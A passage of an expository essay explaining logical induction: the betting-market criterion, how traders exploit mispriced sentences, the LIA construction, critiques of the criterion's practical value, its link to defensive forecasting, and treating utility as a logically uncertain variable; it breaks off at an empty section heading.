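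A truth assignment marks every sentence of the language as true or false. On day n, the test uses the truth assignments that mark everything on the list D<sub>n</sub> as true and follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not". For example, an assignment that marks "φ or ψ" as true must mark at least one of φ and ψ as true. The assignments don't have to agree with any other mathematical fact. On day 1, some of them mark 1+1=2 as false, because nothing on the list excludes that yet. Fewer assignments remain as the list grows.

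This is how the test avoids demanding logical omniscience. A bookie who has already computed a digit of pi might sell a ticket on it that he knows will lose. He no longer wins in every case that counts, because some of the remaining truth assignments make the ticket pay, and in those he owes a dollar. His sale counts as a risk until the deductive process lists a proof that the ticket loses.

### Traders and exploitation

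A trader is a strategy that buys and sells shares each day based on all the prices so far, including that day's. If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30, an order to buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ costs $1.20 − $0.60 = $0.60. At market prices, every order has a net value of zero, because the shares are worth what the trader pays for them. A trader can profit only if prices differ from what the shares turn out to be worth.

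Let T<sub>i</sub>(φ) be the number of shares of φ that the trader buys on day i, with a negative number for a sale. For a truth assignment W, let W(φ) be 1 if W marks φ as true and 0 otherwise. The trader's net worth on day n, according to W, is the sum of

T<sub>i</sub>(φ) × (W(φ) − P<sub>i</sub>(φ))

over all sentences φ and all days i up to n. Its net worth is plausible if W is one of the truth assignments that remain on day n. The trader exploits the market if its plausible net worth, over all days and all remaining assignments, is bounded below but not above. In other words, there is a fixed sum that it never risks exceeding, but no limit to what it might gain.

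A market passes the test, and is a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if some program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so the computing time allowed can grow each day, but not exponentially. The choice of polynomial time is partly a matter of convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit on the traders would allow cruder markets that take less time to compute. They also give an algorithm that produces a passing market for any deductive process, so a computable market can pass the test.

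### Three examples

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process first lists the sentence on day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50, and in some remaining truth assignments all its shares are worthless. From day 100 onwards, each share is worth $1 in every remaining assignment, so the trader is $50 ahead on day 100 and $500 ahead on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its gains grow without limit while it never risks more than $49.50.

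The reasoner could have stopped this by raising the price to $1, even as late as day one million. By then the trader would have made about half a million dollars, and it would have made nothing more afterward. Because that profit is bounded, the trader would not have exploited the market.

The next trader compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of its double negation, "not not φ". If the prices differ by δ, it buys δ shares of the cheaper sentence and sells δ of the more expensive one. For example, if φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50, it buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5. Every remaining truth assignment gives the two sentences the same value, so the payoffs cancel and the trader keeps 1 cent. In general it makes δ² dollars a day without risk. If a gap of 10 cents kept coming back, the trader's profit would grow without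 limit, so in a market that passes the test the gap must shrink towards zero.

In the third example, a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. The theory proves "φ or ψ" but never proves either sentence alone. Before "φ or ψ" appears on the list, both sentences might be false and the trader might lose its $5. Afterwards, at least one is true in every remaining assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices stayed the same and the trader kept buying, it would exploit the market, even though the deductive process never proves or disproves either sentence.

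De Finetti left out events that nobody could verify. In logical induction, a trader can profit without receiving a payout, because the test counts what the trader's shares would be worth in every case not yet ruled out. The prices of claims that nobody will ever settle must therefore still be consistent with one another.

### Why orders must be continuous

A trader's orders may depend on the prices, but only continuously, which means that a small enough change in a price changes the order by as little as you like. This condition is needed because some sentences are about the market itself. A market is a program, so a formal language that can describe programs can describe the market. Such a language can express a sentence χ that is true exactly when the price of χ on a certain day is below 50 cents.

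If χ costs 40 cents that day, it is true, and anyone who buys a share gains 60 cents. If it costs 50 cents or more, it is false, and anyone who sells a share keeps the whole price. A trader that bought one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold one otherwise would therefore gain at least 50 cents at any price. It could exploit any market by betting on a new sentence of this kind each time its earlier bets had settled, so no market could pass the test.

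The continuity condition excludes this trader because its order jumps from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. A permitted trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change its order gradually in between. At 50 cents it places no order, so it makes nothing even though the sentence is false and overpriced. More generally, if a continuous trader would buy at one price and sell at another, it must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the restriction to reading the prices with limited precision.

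"Logical Induction" also proves how a market that passes this test prices sentences about its own prices. If the nth sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents, then in any logical inductor that price approaches 80 cents as n grows. The paper illustrates this with a friend who owns a precise brain scanner and asks how confident you are that your confidence in this very claim will be below 80 percent at ten o'clock tomorrow. If you become sure that it will be, your confidence is above 80 percent and the claim is false. If you become sure that it won't be, your confidence is below 80 percent and the claim is true. Your confidence is stable only when it is so close to 80 percent that you can't tell which side the scanner will find it on.

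### Prices settle down

Each proof that passing markets share a property works by showing that an efficient trader could exploit any market without it. The traders described below make sudden decisions, such as buying whenever a price falls below 40 cents. The full proofs replace them with continuous traders that behave almost the same way.

In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, P<sub>∞</sub>(φ). Suppose instead that the price fell below 40 cents infinitely often and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share below 40 cents, sell it above 60, and repeat. It would make at least 20 cents each time and never hold more than one share, so it would exploit the market. The same argument works for any two prices, however close together.

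The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. If the theory proves φ but its price settles at 95 cents, a trader can wait until φ is on the list and then make about 5 cents a day by buying shares. For the same reason, the price of φ must settle at zero if the theory refutes it. Suppose φ and ψ can't both be true, and their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while "φ or ψ" settles at 80. Once the list rules out both being true, a trader can sell a share of "φ or ψ" for 80 cents, buy one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70, and keep 10 cents a day, because the payouts cancel in every remaining assignment. The mathematician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that prices without these faults amount to a probability distribution over all the truth assignments consistent with the theory.

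The limiting prices are therefore coherent in the old sense, and the limiting price of every theorem is $1. Getting theorems right in the limit is easy, however. A reasoner could do it by pricing every sentence at zero and changing the price to $1 when a proof appeared. A logical inductor differs from this reasoner in how it prices sentences before their proofs appear.

### Believing theorems before they are proved

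Suppose a computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory can't prove this in general. The theory can prove the claim for any particular input by running the program, but with input n this takes 10<sup>n</sup> days. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". These sentences are easy to write down, even though φ<sub>20</sub> won't appear on the list until day 10<sup>20</sup>.

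The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction concerns the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day n, long before its proof. For any efficiently computable sequence of theorems,

P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) → 1 as n → ∞

Suppose instead that this price were below 95 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share for less than 95 cents, wait until the process proved the sentence, gain at least 5 cents, and buy another share the next time the price was below 95 cents. It would have only one unsettled share at a time, so it would never risk more than 95 cents, and its gains would grow without limit.

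Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematicians Ramanujan and Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas without proofs, and Hardy checked them. After enough had turned out to be correct, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones he could not prove. The result also holds for rates faster than one sentence a day. The even-numbered theorems and the odd-numbered theorems each form an efficiently computable sequence, so the market must eventually keep up with two theorems a day, and the same reasoning extends to any polynomial rate.

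The market's prices must also be consistent with the relations between sentences that are still undecided. For each input, exactly one of three claims is true: the program outputs 0, it outputs 1, or it outputs 2. If the prices of these claims on day n added up to $1.10 infinitely often, a trader could sell one share of each, pay out $1 when the program finished, and keep 10 cents. The three prices must therefore approach a total of $1, even though the reasoner can't tell which of them should be high.

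In the discussion under Yuan's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, extended this to analogies. If two efficiently computable lists of hard sentences are usually true or false together, a logical inductor's prices for one list will follow its prices for the other, except where it has better evidence. He added that if human mathematicians have a method for making good guesses, an efficient program could presumably use it to trade, and the market's prices would have to become at least as accurate as those guesses. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies can be written as two matching lists of sentences. That seems a fair objection, because the theorem applies only once somebody has turned the analogy into such lists, and finding the right lists may be most of the work.

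### Digits of pi

The sentence "the nth digit of pi is a 7" is provable for some n and refutable for others, so provability induction doesn't help with a list of such sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues consider positions in pi given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could compute the digits by the day the sentences about them have to be priced. Each sentence should ideally be priced at about 10 cents until its digit is known.

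*Logical Induction* defines a sequence of sentences as pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every feasible method of selecting infinitely many sentences from it, the proportion of true sentences among those selected approaches p. The method may use the market's prices. If a sequence is pseudorandom in this sense, the price of its nth sentence on day n approaches p.

Here too, a trader could exploit the price if it kept returning to 15 cents, by selling a share each time. The trader would pay a dollar on about one share in ten, so it would make about 5 cents a share on average. It would have to cap the number of unsettled shares it had sold, because in the worst case not yet ruled out they all pay out, and without a cap its possible losses would grow without limit.

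Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are pseudorandom in this sense. Yuan points out that mathematicians have not even proved that each digit appears a tenth of the time. A price of 10 cents is appropriate only if no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance. If one did, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to become more accurate.

Good prices can still look bad when checked against results. For example, a sequence of sentences might be divided into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each block are all true if a certain distant digit of pi is even and all false otherwise, with a different digit for each block. A price of 50 cents is right for every sentence. But if the fifth block is true, at least 90 percent of the first 11,111 sentences are true, and if the sixth is then false, the proportion falls to 10 percent or less. The calibration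 guarantee therefore covers only cases where the proportion settles down. If a logical inductor gives prices near 80 cents infinitely often, and the proportion of true sentences among those settles, it settles near 80 percent.

### Sentences that stay open

If a sentence can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms, its limiting price in a logical inductor is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a sentence φ fell towards zero. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on one share when the price was below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it was below 25, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but the number of shares it held would grow without limit. Since the theory never refutes φ, there is always a truth assignment not yet ruled out in which φ is true and every share is worth $1. The trader's plausible net worth would therefore be unbounded, so the price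 can't go to zero. The same argument applied to "not φ" shows that the price of φ can't go to $1.

This trader never receives anything. It gains only in truth assignments that nobody can exclude, and φ may well be false. The exploitation is therefore more hypothetical than in the case of "1+1=2", where the trader does collect. Someone who thinks a loss matters only if it can happen will find the argument less persuasive here, but both cases count as exploitation under the definition.

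The requirement is useful because, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a reasoner can easily update on a new assumption it had not already dismissed, but has trouble if it had given that assumption a probability of zero. The market's limiting price for an open sentence φ also has a lower bound. If the shortest program that prints φ is about k bits long, the price is at least C × 2<sup>−k</sup>, where C is a constant that depends on the market. This minimum is higher for short, simple claims than for long, arbitrary ones.

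However, a logical inductor can never become certain of a true generalisation that its axioms can't prove. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, its axioms can't prove that it is. The market's price for "there is no contradiction in proofs up to this length" will approach $1 for any length a program can calculate, but its limiting price for "there is no contradiction at all" stays below $1. Gaifman had suggested that a good reasoner should approach certainty in a general claim as more of its instances are confirmed. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, no computable method can do this and also have coherent beliefs in the limit, so they gave up Gaifman's condition and kept computability and coherence.

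### Ruined days

All these results concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days and one is a logical inductor, so is the other. One can therefore set every price in a logical inductor to zero on day 23, or replace its first billion days with arbitrary prices, and still have a logical inductor.

The main reason is simple. In a finite number of days a trader makes only finitely many trades, so the bad prices can add only a finite amount to its winnings. Exploitation requires unlimited winnings, and a finite amount makes no difference to that. (A full proof also has to deal with traders whose later orders depend on the ruined prices.)

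This weakens the claim to have improved on earlier proposals, which let a reasoner be 99 percent sure of a digit of pi, for no reason, until it had a proof. A logical inductor can't make this mistake about an endless series of digits, but it can still be arbitrarily confident about any single digit until it has a proof, and even for some time afterwards.

An agent's prices today can violate ordinary coherence, but no finite sequence of prices can violate the logical induction criterion, because every such sequence is the beginning of some market that satisfies it. A finite sequence can't show that a market satisfies the criterion either, since a market with excellent prices for a billion days may fail afterwards. So it is not obvious how an agent could use the criterion to decide what to believe.

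### Can the test guide an agent?

A blogger who gives his name as Rob argued in a forum discussion called *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* that the definition of exploitation leaves out necessary information. It covers whether a trader can win without limit, but not how soon the market stops the trader from winning. The market learns each pattern to within a given margin by some day, but there may be no day by which it has learned all the patterns in an infinite collection, or even the ones somebody cares about.

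He compared two ways of finding where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method usually gets close within a few steps. Testing every fraction one at a time, in an arbitrary order, would also eventually get as close as one liked. Both methods converge, so a test of convergence alone can't distinguish them, even though only the first is useful.

A researcher who had developed a related theory of forecasting replied that much of theoretical computer science consists of results about the long run. On this view, logical induction proves that certain demands on a reasoner are compatible, and practical methods can come later. The researcher also thought that some things inevitably take longer to learn than others. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for a million days, no reasoner can tell them apart sooner. Ordinary Bayesian learning is also uneven, since it takes longer to arrive at a hypothesis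 that started with a low probability.

The comparison with Bayesian learning is reasonable up to a point, but another participant thought logical induction was in a worse position, because no program can compute how many days one has to wait before the price of a sentence is close to its limit. Suppose one could, and for each sentence we waited until the price was within 25 cents of its limit. Every provable sentence would then cost at least 75 cents and every refutable one at most 25, so we could separate the two kinds by checking whether the price was above 50 cents. Logicians have proved that no program can make this separation for a theory such as Peano arithmetic.

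This argument applies to every computable method whose probabilities approach 1 for theorems and 0 for whatever the theory refutes, not just to logical induction. It is a good reason not to treat today's prices as approximations to the final ones, but it doesn't favour any rival method. The better defence of today's prices is that they agree with patterns the reasoner could already have noticed. The participant replied that these guarantees also hold only "eventually", and the criterion doesn't specify when.

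The test may also be too strong, according to the post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, because it appears to restrict how a market approaches its limit. A market that used the final prices P<sub>∞</sub> from the first day would fail. Roughly, take an endless series of yes-or-no questions that the theory leaves open. Under any fixed coherent prices, some series of answers has a joint price that at least halves with each question. A trader can use this to build up shares that cost little in total but are worth an unlimited amount if all those answers are right.

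The test is odd because it accepts a billion days of nonsense and rejects the perfected probabilities. The rejection matters little in practice, because no program can compute a logical inductor's final prices for arithmetic, so no agent could adopt them. But it makes it hard to treat the criterion as a measure of how close an agent is to the right beliefs. The criterion applies more naturally to the agent's method of revising its beliefs. An agent can reject a method that would let some efficient bettor win from it forever, even if no single day's prices prove the method bad.

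That still leaves too many methods, including those that begin with a billion days of nonsense. In the same discussion, the forecasting researcher agreed that the criterion is too weak by itself and offered a stronger result for the construction behind it. The construction gives each betting strategy a weight. If a strategy has never risked more than a certain amount, its winnings by any given day are limited. The limit is inversely proportional to its weight, so a strategy with a tenth of the weight may win up to ten times as much before the prices adjust.

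A limit on how much a simple strategy can win from the agent does apply on particular days, so one can check whether a strategy has already exceeded it without waiting forever. The two sides in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* ended fairly close on this point. Rob thought a good ordering of the traders might make such methods work well, and the researcher wanted to give simpler strategies more weight because simple patterns are more likely to matter. Neither the ordering nor the weights follow from the criterion, so an agent that has to make one irreversible decision next week would depend mostly on how well somebody had chosen them.

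## How to build prices that pass the test

Garrabrant and colleagues build a logical inductor with an algorithm they call LIA. Each day it combines a growing number of efficient traders into one large trader, then searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. Its three parts, Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker, work from a list of all the efficient traders.

### Listing the traders

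No program can reliably decide whether another program runs in polynomial time, so LIA can't pick out the efficient traders directly. Instead, it pairs every program M with every polynomial f and runs M for at most f(n) steps on day n. If f(n) is n², M gets 100 steps on day 10 and 10,000 on day 100. If M prints valid orders within the limit, LIA uses them. Otherwise, that trader makes no trades that day.

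Every pair is therefore an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears on the list at least once. Trader k starts trading on day k.

M prints a formula that gives the size of its order at every possible price. LIA needs the whole formula to work out how the trader would react to prices LIA has not set yet.

### Capping the losses

Many traders on the list would lose money without limit. If LIA simply added all the orders together, these losses could cancel out the winnings of a good trader, and prices that kept the total down might still let the good trader win forever. Budgeter therefore gives each trader a budget of b dollars and adjusts its orders on day n as follows:

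- If the trader's net worth had already fallen to −b on an earlier day, in any truth assignment that remained on that day, Budgeter cancels this order and all later ones.
- Otherwise, Budgeter shrinks the order until the trader can afford the worst result.

To find the right size, let V(W) be the trader's net worth so far according to a remaining truth assignment W, and let L(W) be what today's order would lose. Budgeter multiplies the order by the smallest value, over all remaining W, of

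1 / max(1, L(W) / (b + V(W)))

If the trader has $1 left and its order could lose $2, this factor is ½.

The trader described earlier buys a share of "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, both before and after the deductive process lists the sentence on day 100. With a budget of $10, it has to stop after 20 days, and its profit never exceeds $10. With a budget of $50, it never has to stop, because it never risks more than $49.50. Any trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, so a large enough budget leaves its orders unchanged. There is no way to know in advance how large that budget must be, so LIA includes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget.

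Budgeter is the only part of LIA that uses the deductive process. When the process lists a theorem, traders that sold it have lost money in every remaining truth assignment, while traders that bought it no longer have to allow for the cases in which it was false. The buyers can then place larger orders than the sellers, which moves prices.

### One combined trader

TradingFirm adds up the orders of all these copies, weighting those of trader k with budget b by 2<sup>−k−b</sup>. Trader 1 with a $1 budget gets a weight of ¼, and trader 3 with a $50 budget gets 2<sup>−53</sup>. LIA can compute this infinite sum because only the first n traders are active on day n, and above a certain budget all copies of a trader place the same order, so LIA can add their weights in one step.

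The combined trader can never lose more than the weighted sum of all the budgets:

(½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) × (1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + …) = 1 × 2 = 2 dollars

If any trader on the list exploited the market, some copy of it would too. The combined trader would then receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on everything else, so it would also exploit the market. LIA therefore only has to set prices that the combined trader can't exploit.

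### Prices that leave nothing to gain

MarketMaker takes the combined trader's formula for day n and searches for prices at which the trader's order gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars under any truth assignment. The limit is 50 cents on day 1 and halves each day after that.

With only one sentence to price, a suitable price exists. Let D(p) be the number of shares the combined trader orders at price p. If D(p) is positive at every price, MarketMaker can set the price at $1, because nobody gains by paying $1 for a share that is worth at most $1. If D(p) is negative at every price, MarketMaker can set the price at $0, because nobody gains by selling a share for nothing. In every other case, D(p) is zero at some price because the orders are continuous, and at that price the trader orders nothing.

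With several sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of the others, so MarketMaker can't set the prices one at a time. The proof uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, while keeping every price between 0 and 1:

new price = max(0, min(1, p + D(p)))

The possible prices of m sentences form an m-dimensional cube, and the rule maps this cube continuously into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every such map leaves at least one point unmoved. At that point, the combined trader buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, since any other order would move the price. Its trade therefore gains nothing under any truth assignment.

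The prices at this point may be irrational numbers, which MarketMaker can't write down in full. But because the orders are continuous, there are nearby fractions at which the trader gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars. MarketMaker tries lists of fractions until it finds one that works. It can check each list because the order involves only finitely many sentences, which can be true or false in only finitely many combinations. All other sentences get a price of zero that day.

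### Clearing a market by hand

Suppose trader A orders 0.9 − p shares of a sentence φ and trader B orders 3(0.5 − p), where a negative order is a sale. We can ignore their weights.

| Price | A's order | B's order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The total order is 2.4 − 4p, so the market clears at 60 cents. This is the average of A's 90 cents and B's 50 cents, with B weighted three times as heavily because its orders change three times as fast with the price. Together, A and B gain nothing whether φ is true or false. If φ is true, A gains 12 cents and B loses 12. If φ is false, A loses 18 cents and B gains 18.

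Market prices become more accurate as traders who bet badly run out of money. Suppose A and B trade in a new sentence each day, and each sentence turns out to be true by the next day. If B has a budget of $3 and loses 12 cents a day, its money runs out after 25 days. After that only A is left, and the price rises to 90 cents.

Following the price-adjustment rule step by step would not find the price of 60 cents. Starting from 50 cents, the rule moves the price to 90 cents, then to zero, then to $1, and the price then keeps alternating between zero and $1. Brouwer's theorem proves that a fixed point exists but doesn't provide a quick way to find it, so MarketMaker has to search.

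Suppose the trader from the previous section that compares φ with "not not φ" joins A and B. If the two sentences cost p and q, it orders q − p shares of φ and p − q shares of "not not φ". The market for "not not φ" clears only if p = q, so both sentences cost 60 cents, even though A and B never trade in "not not φ". A trader can thus improve the prices by correcting a single kind of inconsistency, without estimating whether φ is true. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this an important difference from the usual methods of combining experts, in which every expert has to make predictions.

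### Why no trader can exploit the result

Over all days, the combined trader gains less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar in any truth assignment, so it doesn't exploit the market. If any trader on the list exploited the market, the combined trader would too. So no efficient trader exploits the market, and LIA's prices are a logical inductor.

The same argument puts a figure on the limit to each trader's winnings mentioned in the previous section. If trader k never loses as much as b dollars and gains G, the combined trader gains at least 2<sup>−k−b</sup>G − 2 dollars. Since this must be less than 1,

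G < 3 × 2<sup>k+b</sup>

For trader 3 with a budget of $50, the limit is about $27 quadrillion. The guarantee holds, but for most traders it is far too weak to matter in practice.

The proof works for any class of traders that a program can list, and for any deductive process. The sentences need not be mathematical. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest using some to represent the pixels of a webcam image, so that prices in a single market would reflect observations as well as proofs.

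LIA works with every deductive process, which may also answer the complaint that the test rejects a market that uses the perfected final prices from the first day. Unpublished work, with a proof mostly by Sam Eisenstat, relaxes the test so that constant prices can pass. As one participant remembers the result, any method that passes the relaxed test for every deductive process also passes the original test. If so, the two tests differ only for markets designed for one particular deductive process.

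### Running time

LIA has no definite running time, because the search depends on the order in which it lists traders and fractions. The search can be very long. Suppose the combined trader deals in ten sentences and MarketMaker tries only prices in whole cents. There are 101<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>20</sup>, possible price lists, and MarketMaker may have to check each one against 1,024 combinations of true and false. At a billion checks a second, a full search would take more than three million years. Whole cents would also soon be too coarse, since by day 20 the combined trader is allowed to gain at most a millionth of a dollar. Budgeter adds to the running time, because its formulas need a separate term for each combination, and every new sentence doubles the number of combinations.

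A public Python implementation avoids the worst of this by having the user supply the traders. In its worked example, one trader buys a share of "Socrates is a man" when the price is below 80 cents, and the program finds a price at which the trader's order is zero. The implementation is useful for studying the algorithm, but it protects the prices only against the traders the user supplies.

A better algorithm might take less time each day, though it might also learn more slowly. Garrabrant and colleagues leave this trade-off as an open problem. Even with a faster algorithm, no program could compute how long each price will take to get close to its limit.

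The logical induction algorithm (LIA) isn't intended for practical use. *Logical Induction* compares it with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but practical methods of combining predictions follow the same basic idea. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as an option for agents that would otherwise learn only whether a limited search found a proof.

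### Every logical inductor is a market

John Wentworth, who also writes on the theory of agency, argued that every logical inductor, not only LIA, has the same prices as some market of this kind. The market contains all the efficient traders, each with a budget, and one extra trader M.

M takes the other side of every trade. If the efficient traders together buy 0.4 shares at the logical inductor's prices, M sells them 0.4 shares, so the market clears. M loses whatever the others gain. A finite budget can cover those losses if the others' total gain is bounded, but M would eventually run out of money if the prices were exploitable.

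Infinitely many bounded gains can add up to an unbounded total, even when the traders' budgets have a finite sum. Giving each trader a small enough weight, based on how much it can win from the logical inductor in question, prevents this. Also, if M cancels the other orders at every price, the market clears at every price, not just the intended one. M can fix this by ordering an additional p* − p shares of each sentence, where p is the current price and p* is the intended price. The extra order is zero at p*, so it costs M nothing there.

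In the example with A and B, M can raise the price from 60 to 70 cents by buying 0.4 shares whatever the price, which makes the total order 2.8 − 4p. M loses 28 cents if φ is false, but it can repeat the trade for as long as its money lasts.

In Bayesian reasoning, a prior is the set of probabilities one holds before seeing the evidence. Here, M and the order and weights of the other traders have a similar role. To start the market with particular opinions, one can give M those opinions and enough money to back them. M can even keep prices nonsensical for a billion days, provided that its total losses are finite. Wentworth's result therefore describes what all logical inductors have in common but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

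*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) studies the related problem of how complex a prior over statements of arithmetic has to be. The more a language can express, the harder it is to find a simple prior for it. The paper takes computability as the ideal and proposes a framework with priors that have relatively low complexity and can be defined by formulas of arithmetic. LIA's daily prices are computable, but its final prices are not.

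More broadly, Wentworth thinks that many arguments from unexploitability to a utility function lead to a market instead under weaker assumptions, and that theorists should often model an agent as a market of smaller agents. His proof doesn't establish either claim, since it concerns the prices of sentences and not preferences, but it gives a reason to look for a similar result about value.

### Defensive forecasting

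The method MarketMaker uses for a single sentence is older than logical induction. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes a game between a forecaster, a sceptic and reality. In each round, the sceptic announces a continuous function S(p), which gives the size of his bet at each price p. The forecaster then chooses p, and reality reveals an outcome y, which is 0 or 1. The sceptic's capital changes by S(p)(y − p).

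The forecaster can always prevent the sceptic's capital from growing. She chooses a price at which S is zero. If S is always positive, she sets the price to 1, and if S is always negative, she sets it to 0. This works even if the outcomes are chosen to make her forecasts look bad.

Vovk and colleagues used this result to turn tests of forecasts into methods of forecasting. They start with a betting strategy that would get rich if the forecasts had a certain fault, then make forecasts that defeat it. The forecasts are only as good as the test. For example, if the strategy checks only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, the forecaster can forecast 1 whenever her past forecasts were too low in total and 0 whenever they were too high. Her forecasts are useless, even though her total error never exceeds 1.

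A better test compares each possible forecast with the errors of similar forecasts in the past:

S(p) = Σ exp(−(p − p<sub>i</sub>)² / 4σ²) × (y<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>)

The sum covers all earlier rounds i, and a small σ gives weight only to forecasts very close to p. Vovk and colleagues tried this with σ = 0.01 on 1,000 random bits. The forecasts were almost the same as those from Laplace's rule, which roughly follows the proportion of 1s so far. They then added 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began, and rose again during the ones after staying around 0.5 for a while.

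They found each forecast by repeatedly halving the interval of possible prices and keeping the half that had to contain a suitable one. Ten halvings narrow the interval to less than a tenth of a cent. This shortcut works for a single price, but LIA has to find the prices of many sentences together.

Logical induction extends the method to all sentences of a language, to all efficient traders at once, and to bets that may never be settled. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* had already extended the original result to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. In their survey of related work, Garrabrant and colleagues credit a 2012 paper on prediction markets by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, but they don't mention defensive forecasting, which is clearly a precursor whether or not they drew on it.

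Vovk and colleagues had also considered a version of the sentence that is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. In their version, an example from the statistician Philip Dawid, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Defensive forecasts approach 0.5, where a continuous betting strategy can't exploit the error. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) shows, similarly, that for any trading rule a program can always carry out, there is a computable market record on which the rule is wrong at every date. A rule that has to answer yes or no can't be protected in the way forecasts are, because it can't give an answer near 0.5.

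Random forecasts can remove the need for the continuity condition. Vovk (2007) showed in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* that one can smooth a discontinuous strategy until it is continuous and then apply the original method. For a yes-or-no outcome, the forecaster needs to randomize between at most two forecasts. Against a trader that buys one share below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, she can toss a coin to choose between prices of 49.9 and 50 cents. The trader's expected gain is then a twentieth of a cent, provided the outcome doesn't depend on the toss. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a different use of randomness, in which traders see random truth values, drawn using the prices as probabilities, instead of the prices themselves.

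Defensive forecasting is still used without the slow search that LIA requires. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a survey, describes it as a way of correcting past mistakes and uses it to derive simple algorithms for many kinds of calibration. These algorithms avoid LIA's slowness because they protect against a chosen set of tests rather than every efficient trader.

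## Putting a logically uncertain variable in the place of the utility function

In a few lines at the end of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski replaced the utility function with a logically uncertain variable (LUV). He wrote that there are several ways to do this and that he hoped to go into the details later.

Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable (LUV) as a formula with a blank for a number, where the theory proves that exactly one number fits the blank. If that number, X, lies between 0 and 1, its expectation on day n is the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n" and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". Utility could fit this definition in at least two ways, as a formula or as an undefined constant. Both constructions are inferred from the definitions, and neither is Demski's own.

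### Utility as a formula

Suppose the agent with the button knows its own program. Let S be the sentence "this program presses the button on some day", and let utility be the number x that satisfies

(S and x = 1) or (not S and x = 0)

Logic alone is enough to prove that exactly one number satisfies the formula, because S is either true or false and can't be both. The formula is therefore a LUV even if no proof ever settles S. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly define a variable that is 1 if there are infinitely many twin primes and 0 otherwise. The expectation of such a variable comes to match the price of the sentence, so if S costs 60 cents, the agent's expectation on Demski's scale from −10 to 10 is 20 × 0.6 − 10 = 2. This expectation doesn't require a program that evaluates the history in which the agent never presses.

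The harder version of the example, in which each day also brings a reward, fits this pattern too. Let R be the discounted total of the rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let utility be 0.6 + 0.4R if the agent ever presses the button and 0.4R if it never does. A history with a press is then worth at least 0.6, and a history without one is worth at most 0.4, so pressing the button always takes priority over the rewards. If S costs 70 cents and the expectation of R is 0.5, expected utility is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62.

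Such expectations can be impossible to compute even when the agent is easy for a computer to simulate. The reviewer of Demski's post gave the example of an agent that picks a random program by tossing coins and presses the button on day n exactly when that program halts after n steps. The chance that the agent ever presses the button is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute.

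Chaitin's constant has a definition, however, so a theory that can express it can treat it as a LUV, and a logical inductor produces a computable estimate of it every day. These estimates converge to a number that is too high. The theory can prove that the constant exceeds any given smaller number, because enough programs eventually halt to show it. It can't prove upper bounds that come arbitrarily close to the constant, because a program could then compute the constant by narrowing the gap between the lower and upper bounds. The final prices therefore give no probability to values that are too low but some probability to values that are too high. The agent always has an expectation it can use, but it will always be slightly too optimistic about the button.

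The formula construction removes the requirement that utility be computable, but somebody still has to define utility in a formal language before the agent starts. This is easy when utility depends on a button, but when it depends on friendship or beauty, it is not much easier than writing the function that reductive utility requires.

### Utility as an undefined constant

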